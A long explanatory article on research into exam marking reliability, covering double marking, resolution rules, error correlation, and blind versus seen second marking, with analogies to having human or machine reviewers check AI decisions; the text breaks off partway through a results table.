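# Second and third reviewers for AI decisions: what research on exam marking shows

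## How exams are marked and what counts as a marking error

Exam markers judge candidates' written work against a common standard and give each piece a number. In England the main public exams are the GCSE, which pupils take at about 16, and the A level, which they take at about 18. Four exam boards set and mark these exams, and a government regulator, Ofqual, oversees the boards. The journalist Dickens wrote in *Inside the exams factory* that about 72,000 markers, nearly all current or retired teachers, marked more than 16 million scripts a year (a script is one candidate's answers to one paper).

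Two competent markers often give the same essay different marks, so researchers have tested since the 1940s what a second marker adds. Ofqual's *Review of Quality of Marking in Exams* (2014) describes this research. Organisations that use AI to make or check decisions now also have to decide whether to add another reviewer, human or machine, and how to combine the judgements. Exams are a good place to study these questions because a researcher can give copies of one script to many markers and compare the marks.

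### How a script gets its mark

Markers follow a mark scheme, which sets out what earns marks. For short factual questions, it lists the points that earn marks. For essays, it describes several levels of quality, and the marker picks the level that fits best and then a mark within it. The principal examiner, the most senior person on a paper, sets the standard, and team leaders each oversee about six to eight markers. Before marking begins, everyone goes through standardisation, a meeting or online exercise in which markers practise on real answers and learn how the principal examiner applies the scheme. Each marker must then mark a sample of answers to the required standard before starting on live scripts, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

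Nine in ten markers now work mainly on screen, and most of them mark single questions instead of whole papers. The board scans each script, splits it into separate answers and sends these to different people, so several markers may contribute to a candidate's total. This removes the halo effect, in which a marker's opinion of one answer influences the marks for the next, and it lets harsh and generous marking cancel out.

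During live marking, senior examiners check samples of each marker's work. On screen, they mostly do this with seed scripts, which carry an agreed mark that the marker cannot see. A marker who strays too far from the agreed marks may have to stop and retrain. The limit depends on the board's tolerance, which is the largest difference between two marks that it accepts without further action. Tolerances vary widely between boards. Ofqual found in 2014 that the International Baccalaureate allowed a difference of 12 to 15 per cent of the available marks in English literature, while Cambridge International Examinations allowed 4 per cent.

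### Hierarchical checking and double marking

In the hierarchical English system, one marker normally decides the mark for an answer, and more senior people check a sample of that marker's work. In double marking, by contrast, two markers each mark the whole piece of work and both marks count towards the result.

Some marking practices in England look like double marking. At the time of Ofqual's 2014 review, two boards had 5 to 10 per cent of answers in the more subjective papers marked twice to monitor the markers. According to *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, some boards in 2017 always used a senior examiner as the second marker and kept that examiner's mark, while others gave the candidate the higher of the two marks unless they differed by more than the tolerance. Neither rule averages the two marks. A check marker gives a second mark that never counts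 and can only trigger a further look.

Several exam systems abroad marked answers twice when Ofqual surveyed them for its *Review of Marking Internationally* (2014). New South Wales averaged two independent marks for extended answers in its Higher School Certificate, and called in a third marker, and sometimes a fourth, when the two marks were too far apart. China's university entrance exam, the Gaokao, sent written answers to two markers at random, and to a third if their marks differed by more than five points. In the writing test of the ACT, an American college entrance exam, the score was the sum of two marks on a six-point scale. Hong Kong added together the closest pair of marks. Each of these is a resolution rule, which turns differing marks into one final mark. Ofqual attributed England's single marking to the number of scripts. That explains the difference from New South Wales, where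 68,409 students took the certificate in 2011, but is less convincing for China, where millions sit the Gaokao every year.

### An AI decision as a mark

Like an exam mark, an AI decision involves a case, a standard, a judge and a result. If an insurer uses an AI model to decide whether claims meet the terms of a policy, the claim corresponds to the exam script, the policy terms to the mark scheme, the model to the marker, and the decision to pay or refuse to the mark. An employee who assesses the claim afresh, and whose view counts equally, is a second marker. One who checks every twentieth claim is closer to a team leader. Ofqual has also published research on AI systems as exam markers.

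Exam marking differs from AI decision-making in several ways. Marks lie on a long scale, so two markers who disagree can settle on a mark in between, and small errors on different questions partly cancel out when the board adds up the marks. Two reviewers of an insurance claim that must be either paid or refused can't compromise in this way. A human marker's bad habits affect only the scripts that person marks, whereas a single AI model may decide every case and repeat the same flaw in each. Some AI decisions can also be checked against later evidence. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious area on a scan was cancer, but no later evidence can show that an essay on *Macbeth* deserved 14 out of 20.

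### Two definitions of the true mark

A marking error is a difference between the mark a script received and the mark it should have received, so counting errors requires a true mark for comparison. Researchers and exam boards define the true mark in two ways.

Official practice relies on seniority. *Research into marking quality*, from the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority (QCA), a predecessor of Ofqual, defines the correct mark as the one that the most senior marker would have given. Exam boards call this the definitive mark. In practice, one or more senior examiners usually decide it, often including the principal examiner, and nobody formally records who took part.

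The other definition comes from classical test theory, which dates back to Charles Spearman in 1904. Meadows and Billington give its basic formula as X = T + E, where X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Nobody can observe the true score directly, but if many people mark the same script and their errors are unrelated, the errors cancel and the average mark approaches it. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues applied both definitions to the same material. For each of 23 papers, they had a team of up to eight markers mark the same 100 scripts. They then compared every mark with the principal examiner's and with the team's median, which they called the consensus mark.

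Each standard has a weakness. The definitive mark can reflect the principal examiner's personal tastes, and Rhead and colleagues accept that it may be wrong where most markers settle on a different one. Examiners may also hide their disagreement with someone senior. For *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues observed meetings of senior examiners. Those in biology argued with their principal examiner more or less as equals, but those in English language deferred and were often reluctant to reveal a mark far from the principal examiner's. Averaging several markers' marks avoids relying on one person's tastes, but it cannot reveal an error that most markers share, such as overrating long answers. If an AI marker learned from human marks, testing it against the human average rewards it for copying the markers' shared mistakes.

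### Severity, inconsistency and blunders

With a true mark in hand, one can split a marker's error into parts:

mark = true mark + severity + inconsistency

Severity is a marker's steady tendency to mark too low or too high. The error is the same on every script, so an exam board that knows its size can correct it by adjusting all of that marker's scores equally. Inconsistency is error that varies from one script to the next. Rescaling can't remove it, because an adjustment that makes one script's mark more accurate makes another's less accurate.

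Researchers can measure severity and inconsistency by subtracting the true mark from the marker's mark on each script in a set. The average difference is the severity, and the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of their spread, is the inconsistency. Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, gives the example of a marker who marks 90 answers to a 15-mark question and averages 0.8 marks below the principal examiner, with a standard deviation of 2.39. If the differences are normally distributed, about 95 per cent of this marker's marks lie between 6 below and 4 above the principal examiner's. Adding 0.8 to every mark would reduce the typical error, the square root of the average squared difference, only from 2.52 to 2.39, because inconsistency makes up nine tenths of the squared error.

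Inconsistency has two sources. A marker may be erratic and give the same script a different mark on another day, or may have a stable but different idea of what good work looks like. Bramley notes that the two are hard to separate in practice. They are easier to separate for AI markers, because a system can mark the same script many times. A system that returns the same mark every time is not erratic, but it may still consistently overrate some scripts and underrate others.

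A blunder is an occasional gross error, such as a missed page, a misread answer or a wrong total. Blunders need separate treatment because most scripts contain none and a few contain a very large one, a pattern that a bell curve describes badly. Even a marker with low severity and low inconsistency can overlook the last page of a booklet.

### Errors and legitimate differences of judgement

A mark can differ from the definitive mark without being a mistake. Ofqual uses "error" only for genuine mistakes and accepts that equally skilled markers will differ over essays. Telling the two apart is difficult. In 2016 Beth Black and Paul Newton proposed four sources of disagreement between markers. A procedural error happens when a marker does not follow the rules, for example by using the wrong mark scheme. An attentional error is a lapse of concentration. Inferential uncertainty arises when the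 answer is too ambiguous to show what the candidate meant. Definitional uncertainty arises when the mark scheme is too imprecise to settle which of two views of the answer's quality is right. In either case of uncertainty, more than one mark may be legitimate.

Morin and colleagues tested this scheme on difficult material, scripts that schools had sent back for a review of marking in summer 2016. They recruited seven groups of experienced examiners, three in biology and four in English language, and gave each group 100 scripts. Each examiner marked 50 scripts with the original marks removed and reviewed 50 with the marks still on them. The researchers picked out 120 answers on which marks varied widely and asked the examiners why in day-long meetings. Two researchers then sorted these answers into the four categories, and a third settled their disagreements. Many answers fell into more than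 one category.

| Source of disagreement | Biology (64 answers) | English language (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty | 51 | 35 |
| Definitional uncertainty | 15 | 48 |

The distinctions can be fine. In biology, one candidate wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", when it is the blood vessels that do so. Some markers saw the expected word and gave the mark, which was an attentional error. In a genetics question where the answer depended on the case of a letter, another candidate wrote an F that could have been a capital or a small letter. Marks ranged from 0 to 2, and neither reading was unreasonable. In English language, the problem was more with the standard. Markers disagreed about an answer with good ideas but badly constructed sentences, because the mark scheme described only answers of even quality. Some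 also relied on surface impressions, including one examiner who said, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway."

All 120 answers fitted the four categories, which Morin and colleagues count as support for their classification, but this support is weaker than it looks. The researchers classed a mark as a misapplication of the mark scheme when the principal examiner and colleagues judged it to be outside the acceptable range, so the line between an error and a legitimate difference again depended on senior opinion. The examiners were also reconstructing their reasons afterwards, and some did not remember what mark they had given. The counts don't show how common each problem is in ordinary marking, because the researchers chose the answers for their difficulty.

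The categories are still useful for anyone who reviews AI decisions, because different errors need different remedies. An attentive second reader can catch a misread word, but an imprecise standard needs to be rewritten, because extra readers can't settle what it means.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between two sets of marks, regardless of which mark is higher. In Bramley's hypothetical data on 90 answers to a three-mark question, the marker matched the correct mark on 70 answers and missed it by one mark on 16, by two marks on 3 and by three marks on 1. The gaps add up to 25 marks, so the mean absolute difference is 0.28 marks.

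Correlation measures how closely two markers agree on the order and relative spacing of the scripts. It runs from −1 to 1, and on these data it is 0.80. Severity does not affect it, so a marker who gives every script exactly three marks too few still has a correlation of 1 with the true marks.

Researchers often report quadratic weighted kappa for automated essay marking. They square the gap between the two marks on each script, add up the squares, and divide this sum by what it would be if chance alone paired one marker's marks with the other's. Kappa is 1 minus the result, so perfect agreement gives 1 and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In Bramley's example the actual sum is 37 and the chance sum about 180, which gives a kappa of 0.79. Unlike correlation, this measure falls when one marker is more severe than the other. It also depends on how widely the marks are spread, so the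 same marking can produce a high kappa on a mixed group of candidates and a low one on a group of similar ability. Bramley's more basic objection to kappa statistics is that an exam board already knows its markers do better than chance and wants to know how far they fall short of perfection.

Candidates most want to know whether their grade is right, and none of these measures shows that. To address this, Rhead and colleagues calculated the chance of receiving the "definitive" grade, the one the definitive marks would give. They used 16.4 million marks, nearly all on seed scripts, that the four boards had collected in summer 2017. For each question they found the mean and standard deviation of the differences between markers' marks and the definitive mark. They then added up the means and the variances (the squared standard deviations) over all the questions in a qualification, assuming that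 errors on different questions are unrelated. This gave a bell curve of likely error around any total mark. The share of the curve inside the definitive grade is the chance of receiving that grade, and the published figure is the average of this chance over the marks that candidates actually obtained.

A candidate's chance of receiving the right grade depends on the width of the grades as well as on the marking. Suppose the error on the total has a standard deviation of 4 marks and each grade covers 10 marks. A candidate whose true mark is in the middle of a grade then has a 79 per cent chance of receiving that grade, and a candidate exactly on a boundary has about a 50 per cent chance. If the grades were 20 marks wide, the candidate in the middle would have a 99 per cent chance, even if the marking were no more accurate.

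The chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature. The chance of receiving a grade within one step of it was above 0.95 for every qualification. These are still the reference figures for England, and Ofqual still relied on its published metrics when it answered a parliamentary question in 2025.

People interpret these figures in opposite ways. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter*, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, treats the definitive mark as the right one and every other grade as a mistake. Rhead and colleagues had already argued that some answers have several legitimate marks but the boards record only one, so a fairer count would give higher figures. They also note that the figures may be too high, because some markers may remember the agreed marks of seed scripts they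 have seen before. The point about legitimate marks is a sound objection to the word "wrong", but it does not help the candidate much. Where the figure is 0.52, nearly half of the candidates would have received a different grade if the senior examiners' standard had been applied to every answer.

### When two markers agree and both are wrong

All of these measures can compare a marker with the true mark, but correlation and kappa often compare two markers with each other. The invented marks out of 20 for the five scripts below show what can go wrong with that comparison. Both markers reward length. Scripts 1 and 3 are long and padded, and scripts 2 and 4 are short and good.

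| Script | True mark | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The mean absolute difference between A and B is 0.4 marks, and their correlation and quadratic weighted kappa are both 0.99. Each differs from the true marks by 2.4 marks on average. A's marks, B's marks and the true marks all add up to 59, so there is no severity for rescaling to correct. Averaging A and B leaves the error at 2.4 marks because their error correlation, the degree to which two markers make the same errors on the same scripts, is 0.97.

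If the next grade starts at 14 marks, script 3 wrongly gets the higher grade and script 4 wrongly gets the lower one. The two marks never differ by more than one, so a check that tolerates a one-mark difference would not flag any of the scripts. If there were no senior examiner and researchers treated the average of A's and B's marks as the true mark, each marker would appear to be only 0.2 marks out.

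## When a second independent mark reduces error

Averaging A's and B's marks on the five invented scripts left the error unchanged, because the two markers made almost identical errors. Averaging helps more when the markers' errors differ. If one gives an essay 3 marks too many and the other gives it 1 too few, the average is only 1 mark too high. Over many scripts, the benefit depends on the size of each marker's errors and how strongly the two markers' errors are correlated.

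### The arithmetic of averaging

Let s be the standard deviation of a marker's errors, or error spread, and let r be the error correlation between two markers. Suppose both have the same spread and no severity, perhaps because the board has already rescaled their marks. The sum of their errors has a variance of s² + s² + 2rs². Halving the sum divides the variance by four, so

variance of the average's error = s²(1 + r)/2

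A single mark has an error variance of s². Averaging it with a second marker's mark halves that variance if the two markers' errors are unrelated (r = 0) and leaves it unchanged if the errors match perfectly (r = 1).

Take an essay worth 40 marks and two markers who each have an error spread of 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, averaging has these effects:

| Error correlation | Error spread of the average | Essays more than 5 marks out, per 100 |
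|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.37 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.85 | 7.9 |
| 1 (same as one marker) | 3.00 | 9.6 |

Even when two markers' errors are unrelated, averaging their marks reduces the spread of errors by only 29 per cent, but large errors become about a fifth as common. Each extra marker reduces the spread by less than the one before. The average of n marks has an error variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where s is the spread of one marker's errors and r is the correlation between markers' errors. This variance never falls below rs². At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of markers would reduce the spread only to 2.12, the same as two markers with unrelated errors.

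Often the second marker is worse than the first. If the worse marker's spread is k times the better one's, a plain average beats the better marker alone only if

k < √(r² + 3) − r

Averaging in a second mark reduces error only if the second marker's spread is less than a certain multiple of the first's. That multiple is 1.73 when their errors are unrelated, 1.30 when the errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5, and 1 when r = 1. On the 40-mark essay, if the first marker has a spread of 3, the second marker's spread must be below 5.2 if their errors are unrelated, or below 3.9 if r = 0.5. If the second marker's spread is 5 and r = 0.5, the average has a spread of 3.5, which is worse than the first mark alone.

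Giving the better marker more weight avoids this loss. The weight on marker 1 that makes the variance as small as possible is

w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

and marker 2 gets the rest. With spreads of 3 and 5 and unrelated errors, the better marker's weight is 0.74 and the error spread is 2.57, against 2.92 for a plain average. At r = 0.5 the weight rises to 0.92 and the spread is 2.98, hardly better than the first marker's 3. Above r = 0.6 the worse marker's weight turns negative, so a candidate would lose marks because the second marker liked the essay. No board could defend that, and the practical course is to drop the second mark.

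According to Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), Cresswell showed in 1983 that adding two marks without weighting them rarely gives the most reliable total, and he proposed formulae for the weights. These depend on good estimates of each marker's spread and of the correlation between their errors, and making those estimates takes many scripts with known marks. If two markers are about equally good, the best weights are close to a half each, so a plain average is almost as reliable.

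Most researchers had no true marks to work with, so they measured how closely markers' marks correlated with each other. The Spearman–Brown formula turns the correlation between two single markers, ρ, into the reliability of an average of n marks, which is the correlation to expect with the average of another n markers:

reliability = nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula treats all agreement between markers as a sign of merit, so it can overstate the accuracy of a pair. Suppose the true marks on the 40-mark essay have a standard deviation of 6, and each marker's errors have a standard deviation of 3. If the two markers' errors are unrelated, their marks correlate at 0.80 and the formula gives 0.89 for the pair. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the shared errors raise the correlation between their marks to 0.90, and the formula gives 0.95. But the average of their marks is less accurate in the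 second case, because its error has a standard deviation of 2.60 instead of 2.12.

### Experiments from 1949 to 1976

Brooks (2004), in *Double Marking Revisited*, describes the experiments that made the case for more than one marker. Wiseman began in 1949 with compositions from the 11-plus, the exam that decided which English children went to selective secondary schools. Four teachers marked each composition independently, and the child received the total of their marks. Wiseman chose teachers whose own marks correlated at 0.7 or more when they marked the same work twice. He did not ask them to agree with each other, because he thought different viewpoints gave a fuller picture of a complex piece of writing. To save time, they marked by general impression, and he argued that three or four quick readings took no longer than one detailed marking.

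Wiseman reported reliabilities of up to 0.946. Later researchers, including Lucas, questioned whether he had measured agreement between markers or only the consistency of the same markers over time. The doubt is reasonable, since by the Spearman–Brown formula four markers reach 0.946 only if any two of them correlate at 0.81, which is high for essays. In 1966 Britton, Martin and Rosen tried the method on 500 English language essays from the O level, the forerunner of the GCSE. Three markers judged general impression and a fourth judged mechanical accuracy. Their combined mark was significantly more reliable than the board's official single mark, even though the board had carefully briefed its markers and moderated their marking.

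Head (1966) tested pairs of markers because he thought exam boards could organise two markers per script but not more. Four experienced biology teachers each marked essay answers from the same 290 O-level candidates. The marks of any two teachers correlated at 0.64 on average. When Head averaged the marks in pairs, the correlation rose to 0.84.

The rise to 0.84 is bigger than the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, since a correlation of 0.64 between single markers should give 0.78 for pairs. The 0.64 and 0.84 come from the same four sets of marks, so luck in the choice of scripts can hardly explain the gap. Overlap between the pairs is a more likely cause. Four teachers make six pairs, and 12 of the 15 possible comparisons between pairs have a teacher in common. That teacher's marks appear on both sides, which raises the expected correlation to 0.89. The average across all 15 comparisons would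 be about 0.87. Head's 0.84 lies between this and the 0.78 expected for pairs with no shared teacher, so 0.78 is the safer estimate of what two markers achieved.

Lucas (1971) studied marking during South Australia's 1969 matriculation biology exam, when markers had 14 days for the scripts of 2,265 candidates. In that time, six examiners also marked the same 44 essays on a scale from 0 to 6. They agreed unanimously on only one essay. Twelve essays received a 0 from one examiner and a 3 from another, although examiners were supposed to give 0 only for a missing or completely irrelevant answer. Lucas compared the reliability of one, two, three and four marks and found that the second marker brought the largest gain. The third and fourth brought smaller but statistically significant gains, and Lucas wondered whether the money could be better spent. The formula also predicts diminishing returns.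 Starting from Head's 0.64, it gives 0.78 for two markers, 0.84 for three and 0.88 for four.

In Wood and Quinn (1976), ten examiners marked the same 100 O-level English language scripts by general impression, which gave 45 possible pairs. Every pair was more consistent than the most consistent single examiner. Wood and Quinn also matched examiners deliberately, using what they knew of each one's marking, but found little advantage over random pairing.

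The average of all ten examiners served as the true mark, which slightly overstates the benefit of pairing because each pair's own marks are part of that average. If ten markers have unrelated errors with a spread of 3, the spread around the group average is 2.85 for a single marker and 1.90 for a pair. This is a reduction of 33 per cent, but the real reduction is 29 per cent.

These results persuaded several boards to mark the more subjective subjects twice. The Joint Matriculation Board checked the effect on grades in 1969. In O-level English language it combined a detailed mark with an impression mark. Without the impression mark, 6.1 per cent of candidates on one paper and 6.4 per cent on the other would have received a different grade. In A-level general studies, where both marks were impression marks, dropping one would have changed about 7 per cent of grades. The board did not establish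 how many of the changes made by the second mark were corrections.

### Cox's objection and Pilliner's reply

In 1967 Cox argued that averaging marks did not mean that markers agreed any better about the value of essays, and was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Four markers with strong, unrelated personal tastes that they always applied in the same way would give an essay nearly the same total if they marked it again a month later, but another team might give it a quite different total.

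Pilliner replied in 1969 that the objection held only in that extreme case, where each marker is highly self-consistent and agrees poorly with the others. If the markers agree to a fair extent about merit, their combined mark expresses the team's consensus, and it becomes more reliable as the team grows. The reply is easy to check with numbers. Let each marker's marks correlate at 0.9 with the same marker's second attempt, and vary the correlation between different markers:

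| Reliability of a four-marker total | Markers correlate at 0.1 | Markers correlate at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The same four mark again | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Four other people mark | 0.31 | 0.86 |

When the same people mark twice, the total looks excellent in both cases, and only marking by a fresh team shows the difference. Lucas found significant agreement among his examiners and concluded that Cox's objection did not apply to them. Wood and Quinn suggested that markers' scores should correlate at about 0.50 to 0.60, which is high enough to answer Cox's objection and still leaves room for different views.

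Pilliner's answer shows that the team has a consensus, but that consensus may still be wrong, as it was for markers A and B. Cox's objection applies equally to running one AI model many times on each case and averaging the results. Averaging removes only the variation between runs. If that variation accounts for one ninth of the error variance, even a thousand runs would reduce an error spread of 3 only to 2.83.

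### Tests against performance in other exams

Comparing an averaged mark with something the markers had no part in can show whether it is more accurate, and not just more repeatable. Cambridge researchers did this with 10,786 seed scripts from 724 GCSE, AS and A-level papers set by the English exam board OCR between 2015 and 2018. Each script had a definitive mark and marks from at least five ordinary markers. The researchers asked which mark better matched the candidate's results in all their other exams.

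The average of the ordinary markers did slightly better than the definitive mark, with a mean correlation of 0.778 against 0.761. The difference was only 0.005 in science and mathematics, but 0.027 in humanities and the other subjects outside science, mathematics and modern languages. When smaller groups of markers were drawn at random, one ordinary marker did noticeably worse than the principal examiner, two did slightly worse, and three or more did better. On this evidence, one principal examiner is equivalent to between two and three ordinary markers.

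Results in other exams are an imperfect standard for judging marks because they reflect general ability. A marker who rewarded fluent writing in a geography paper might match them better than one who looked only at the geography. The researchers considered an explanation of this kind but judged it less likely than the simpler one, that the averages were more accurate. They also included marks from people the board later stopped for poor marking, which probably made the averages less accurate.

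Averaging a principal examiner's mark with an ordinary marker's doesn't always reduce error. If the principal examiner's errors have a spread of 2 and the ordinary marker's have a spread of 3, a plain average is more accurate than the principal examiner's mark alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.25.

The newest evidence on essays comes from Walland and Benton (2026), *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. Ten experienced markers judged 150 GCSE English language essays, with five markers for each essay. They used a simplified scheme, choosing one level for content and organisation and another for technical accuracy, without deciding on a mark within the level. Walland and Benton calculated the reliability of these judgements and their correlation with each candidate's mark on a similar essay in another exam paper.

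| Markers per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The reliabilities follow the Spearman–Brown formula almost exactly, as expected, because the researchers' method divides the variation in marks in much the same way. The correlations with an outside mark, in the right-hand column, are more informative. If averaging removes unrelated errors, the correlation should grow with the square root of the reliability, from 0.62 to 0.74 with five markers. The observed correlation was 0.73, so averaging seems to have improved accuracy. However, part of the correlation could still come from different markers sharing the same tastes.

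Under the simplified scheme, a marker needed 3.1 minutes per essay, against an estimated 8.9 minutes for normal detailed marking. Three quick marks therefore took about as long as one detailed mark, and they correlated better with the other essay (0.71 against 0.63). Wiseman had made essentially the same proposal 77 years earlier.

### Why later studies found small gains

Studies of ordinary exam papers have been much less encouraging. Beth Black analysed 512,224 marks from 21,562 marking events at the exam board OCR, using seed scripts in geography, English, English literature, economics, critical thinking and psychology. Her markers were doing their normal work and marking single questions, unlike those in the older experiments. She found that a second mark brought only small improvements across a range of question types, and minimal gains in the chance that a candidate receives the true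 grade. Fearnley's 2005 experiment at another board also found a small gain.

Ofqual reached a similar result with marks from the 2016 GCSE exams. Dickens reports in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given ‘correct’ grade, Ofqual finds* that double marking would give the correct grade to about one more English candidate in 100. Bringing in a third person when the two marks differed widely would raise the gain to about four in 100. On a 16-mark business studies question, a second marker reduced the chance of a correct grade by about 2 percentage points. Black, by then at Ofqual, called the case for double marking "not compelling".

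In theory, averaging two marks should produce a larger gain. Suppose, as in the earlier example of grade widths, that the total mark has an error spread of 4 and each grade covers 10 marks, with candidates spread evenly across the grade. One marker then gives 68 per cent of candidates the right grade. Averaging two markers' totals raises this to 77 per cent if their errors are unrelated and 72 per cent if the error correlation is 0.5. The correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 for the gain to be only one percentage point, so other factors are probably limiting the gain too.

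The measured benefit of a second mark depends partly on which mark is treated as the true one. A seed script's definitive mark includes the principal examiner's own error, which averaging other markers' marks cannot remove. If that error has a spread of 2 and ordinary markers' errors have a spread of 3, the gap from the definitive mark has a spread of 3.61 for a single marker and 2.92 for a pair. The improvement appears to be 19 per cent, although the pair's real error is 29 per cent lower than a single marker's. Wood and Quinn avoided this problem by using the average of all their examiners as the standard.

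The number of correct grades can also stay the same, or even fall, when error falls. If two markers each give exactly the right mark to 80 per cent of answers, 3 marks too many to 10 per cent and 3 too few to the other 10 per cent, averaging their marks halves the average squared error. But the average is exactly right on only 66 per cent of answers, because an error by either marker changes it unless the other marker's error cancels it. Something similar may explain the business studies result. In an unpublished 2010 analysis of the possible outcomes for individual scripts, Bramley found double marking at least as good as single marking, though the improvement was smaller than one might have expected. His Cambridge colleague Gray was more critical, and argued that the outcome is entirely unpredictable when either marker is inconsistent.

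Averages of two marks also bunch towards the middle, because an essay is less likely to get full marks from two markers than from one. In the 40-mark example, the standard deviation is 6.7 for single marks and 6.4 for averages of two. If a board keeps grade boundaries that suited single marks, some strong candidates will miss the top grade. Wood and Quinn showed that double marking still separates good work from bad more effectively than single marking, so the remedy is to rescale the averages or set new boundaries.

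Part of the difference comes from the exams. Head and Lucas studied essays, while a modern paper may consist largely of short questions on which markers seldom differ. When different people mark different answers in a script, some of their errors cancel in the total even without a second marker. Ofqual suggests that such changes since the 1980s may explain the weaker results.

Researchers may also have missed an easier improvement, which is to adjust marks for differences in markers' severity before averaging them. Benton and Gallacher point out in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* that studies of double marking rarely do this. They reanalysed 150 GCSE English essays that 17 markers had each marked out of 40. They compared these marks with scores from comparative judgement, a method in which examiners repeatedly choose the better of two essays and a statistical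 model turns the choices into scores. The comparative judgement scores matched candidates' other English results better than single marks did. Rescaling the single marks removed the whole advantage of one version of comparative judgement and almost half the advantage of another.

Rescaling and averaging reduce different parts of the error, and a board can do both. Suppose that markers' severities have a spread of 2 and each marker's inconsistency has a spread of 3. A single raw mark then has an error spread of 3.61. Rescaling alone reduces it to 3, averaging two raw marks reduces it to 2.55, and averaging two rescaled marks reduces it to 2.12. Rescaling requires no reading of scripts beyond what a board does to estimate each marker's severity.

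### What a second marker costs

Boards had largely abandoned double marking by the time Brooks reviewed it, mainly because of cost and a shortage of examiners. In the 1970s they processed about 2.5 million O-level and A-level scripts a year, less than a sixth of the modern number. Ofqual's 2014 review estimated that universal double marking would double both the number of examiners needed and the pay bill, which is among the boards' largest costs. All the boards recruit from the same pool, so they would have to take on many inexperienced markers. Under the break-even rule, weak recruits could cancel the benefit of a second mark. In 2016 Ofqual estimated that a system with third markers would need 2.5 times the existing number of examiners.

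Ofqual concluded that better questions and mark schemes would improve reliability more than a second marker, at a fraction of the cost. Brooks considered spending the money for a second marker on doubling the length of the exam and marking it once instead. A second marker reduces only the marking error, while a second essay also reduces the effect of which topic the candidate happened to get. Suppose that marking error on one essay has a spread of 3 and the same candidate's performance varies from essay to essay with a spread of 4, which gives a combined spread of 5. A second marker reduces it to 4.53. A second essay with a different marker takes the same amount of marking and reduces the spread of the average to 3.54. However, every candidate has to sit a longer exam. Similarly, an insurer might do better to ask a claimant for another document than to have two people read the same file.

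Brooks recommended reserving double marking for exams where it brings a proven benefit, which rules out GCSE mathematics, where markers already agree closely. More subjective subjects are the most promising candidates, but Ofqual noted that exam boards usually find it hardest to recruit markers for them. In 2004, Lamprianou suggested getting around the shortage by having one person and one computer program mark every script. A program removes most of the cost of the second mark, but it must still meet the same break-even condition on error spread and error correlation as a human marker.

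## Blind and seen second marking

How closely two markers' errors match depends partly on what the second marker sees. Someone who knows a colleague gave an essay 14 out of 20 may give it 13 when they would otherwise have given it 11. If the 14 was too generous, the second mark contains some of the same error, and averaging the two marks doesn't remove the shared part. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a number someone has already seen.

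### What a second marker may see

Second marking is blind if the second marker sees neither the first marker's marks nor their comments, and seen if the second marker sees either or both. First markers usually leave comments on a script as well as marks. Examiners underline, circle and write abbreviations as they read, according to *Examiners' annotations* (2006). These notes help to justify the mark to a senior examiner, and Crisp and Johnson (2005) suggest in *The use of annotations in examination marking* that writing them may also help the marker to decide.

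In 1985 Cresswell distinguished four kinds of second marking, which could be blind or seen and could use either the full mark scheme or a quicker impression mark based on the same criteria. According to Meadows and Billington, he thought blind second marking with the full scheme was ideal because it repeats the first marking independently.

Exam boards have often used seen marking to supervise markers. At the time of Meadows and Billington's review in 2005, senior examiners re-marked early samples of each marker's work with the marks and comments visible. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) cites a 2012 study by Billington that compared this practice with giving markers clean scripts that already had agreed marks. Markers appeared more accurate when their work was checked with the marks visible than when they marked the clean scripts. Seed scripts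 avoid this problem by hiding the agreed mark from the marker.

### Murphy's and Wilmut's experiments

AQA's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* describes an early experiment on blind and seen second marking, which Roger Murphy published in 1979. Two senior examiners re-marked photocopies of the same 200 scripts. Half of the copies still carried the original marks and comments, and Murphy had removed them from the other half. When the original marks were visible, the new marks correlated with them at 0.94 and differed from them by 2.74 marks on average. On the clean copies, the correlation was 0.87 and the average difference was about twice as large, at 5.51 marks.

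The two halves contained different scripts, so the hundred clean scripts could by chance have been harder to mark. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of that size, but later researchers avoided this problem by using the same scripts in both conditions.

In a 1984 pilot study, Wilmut removed some or all of the marks and comments before re-marking. He pointed out that a comment can draw the second marker's attention to something a fresh reader would have passed over, but if the first marker missed an important point, the second is more likely to miss it too. Crisp and Johnson quote a simpler explanation of Murphy's result from the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that the second examiner sees the first one's choice and takes it into account.

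### Vidal Rodeiro's Greek and English scripts

In 2007 Carmen Vidal Rodeiro, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, compared blind and seen marking in two GCSE subjects. She took 200 scripts from a Classical Greek literature paper worth 60 marks and 200 from an English paper worth 40. In each subject, two assistant examiners each marked 100 scripts blind. Two examiners with more experience each marked 100 scripts blind and the other 100 with the original marks and comments showing. Every script therefore received two new blind marks and one new seen mark. If a new mark differed from the original by more than 10 per cent of the paper's total marks, the principal examiner read the script and decided the mark, a step called reconciliation.

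| Subject and second marker | Average gap from first mark | Same mark as first marker | Scripts needing reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
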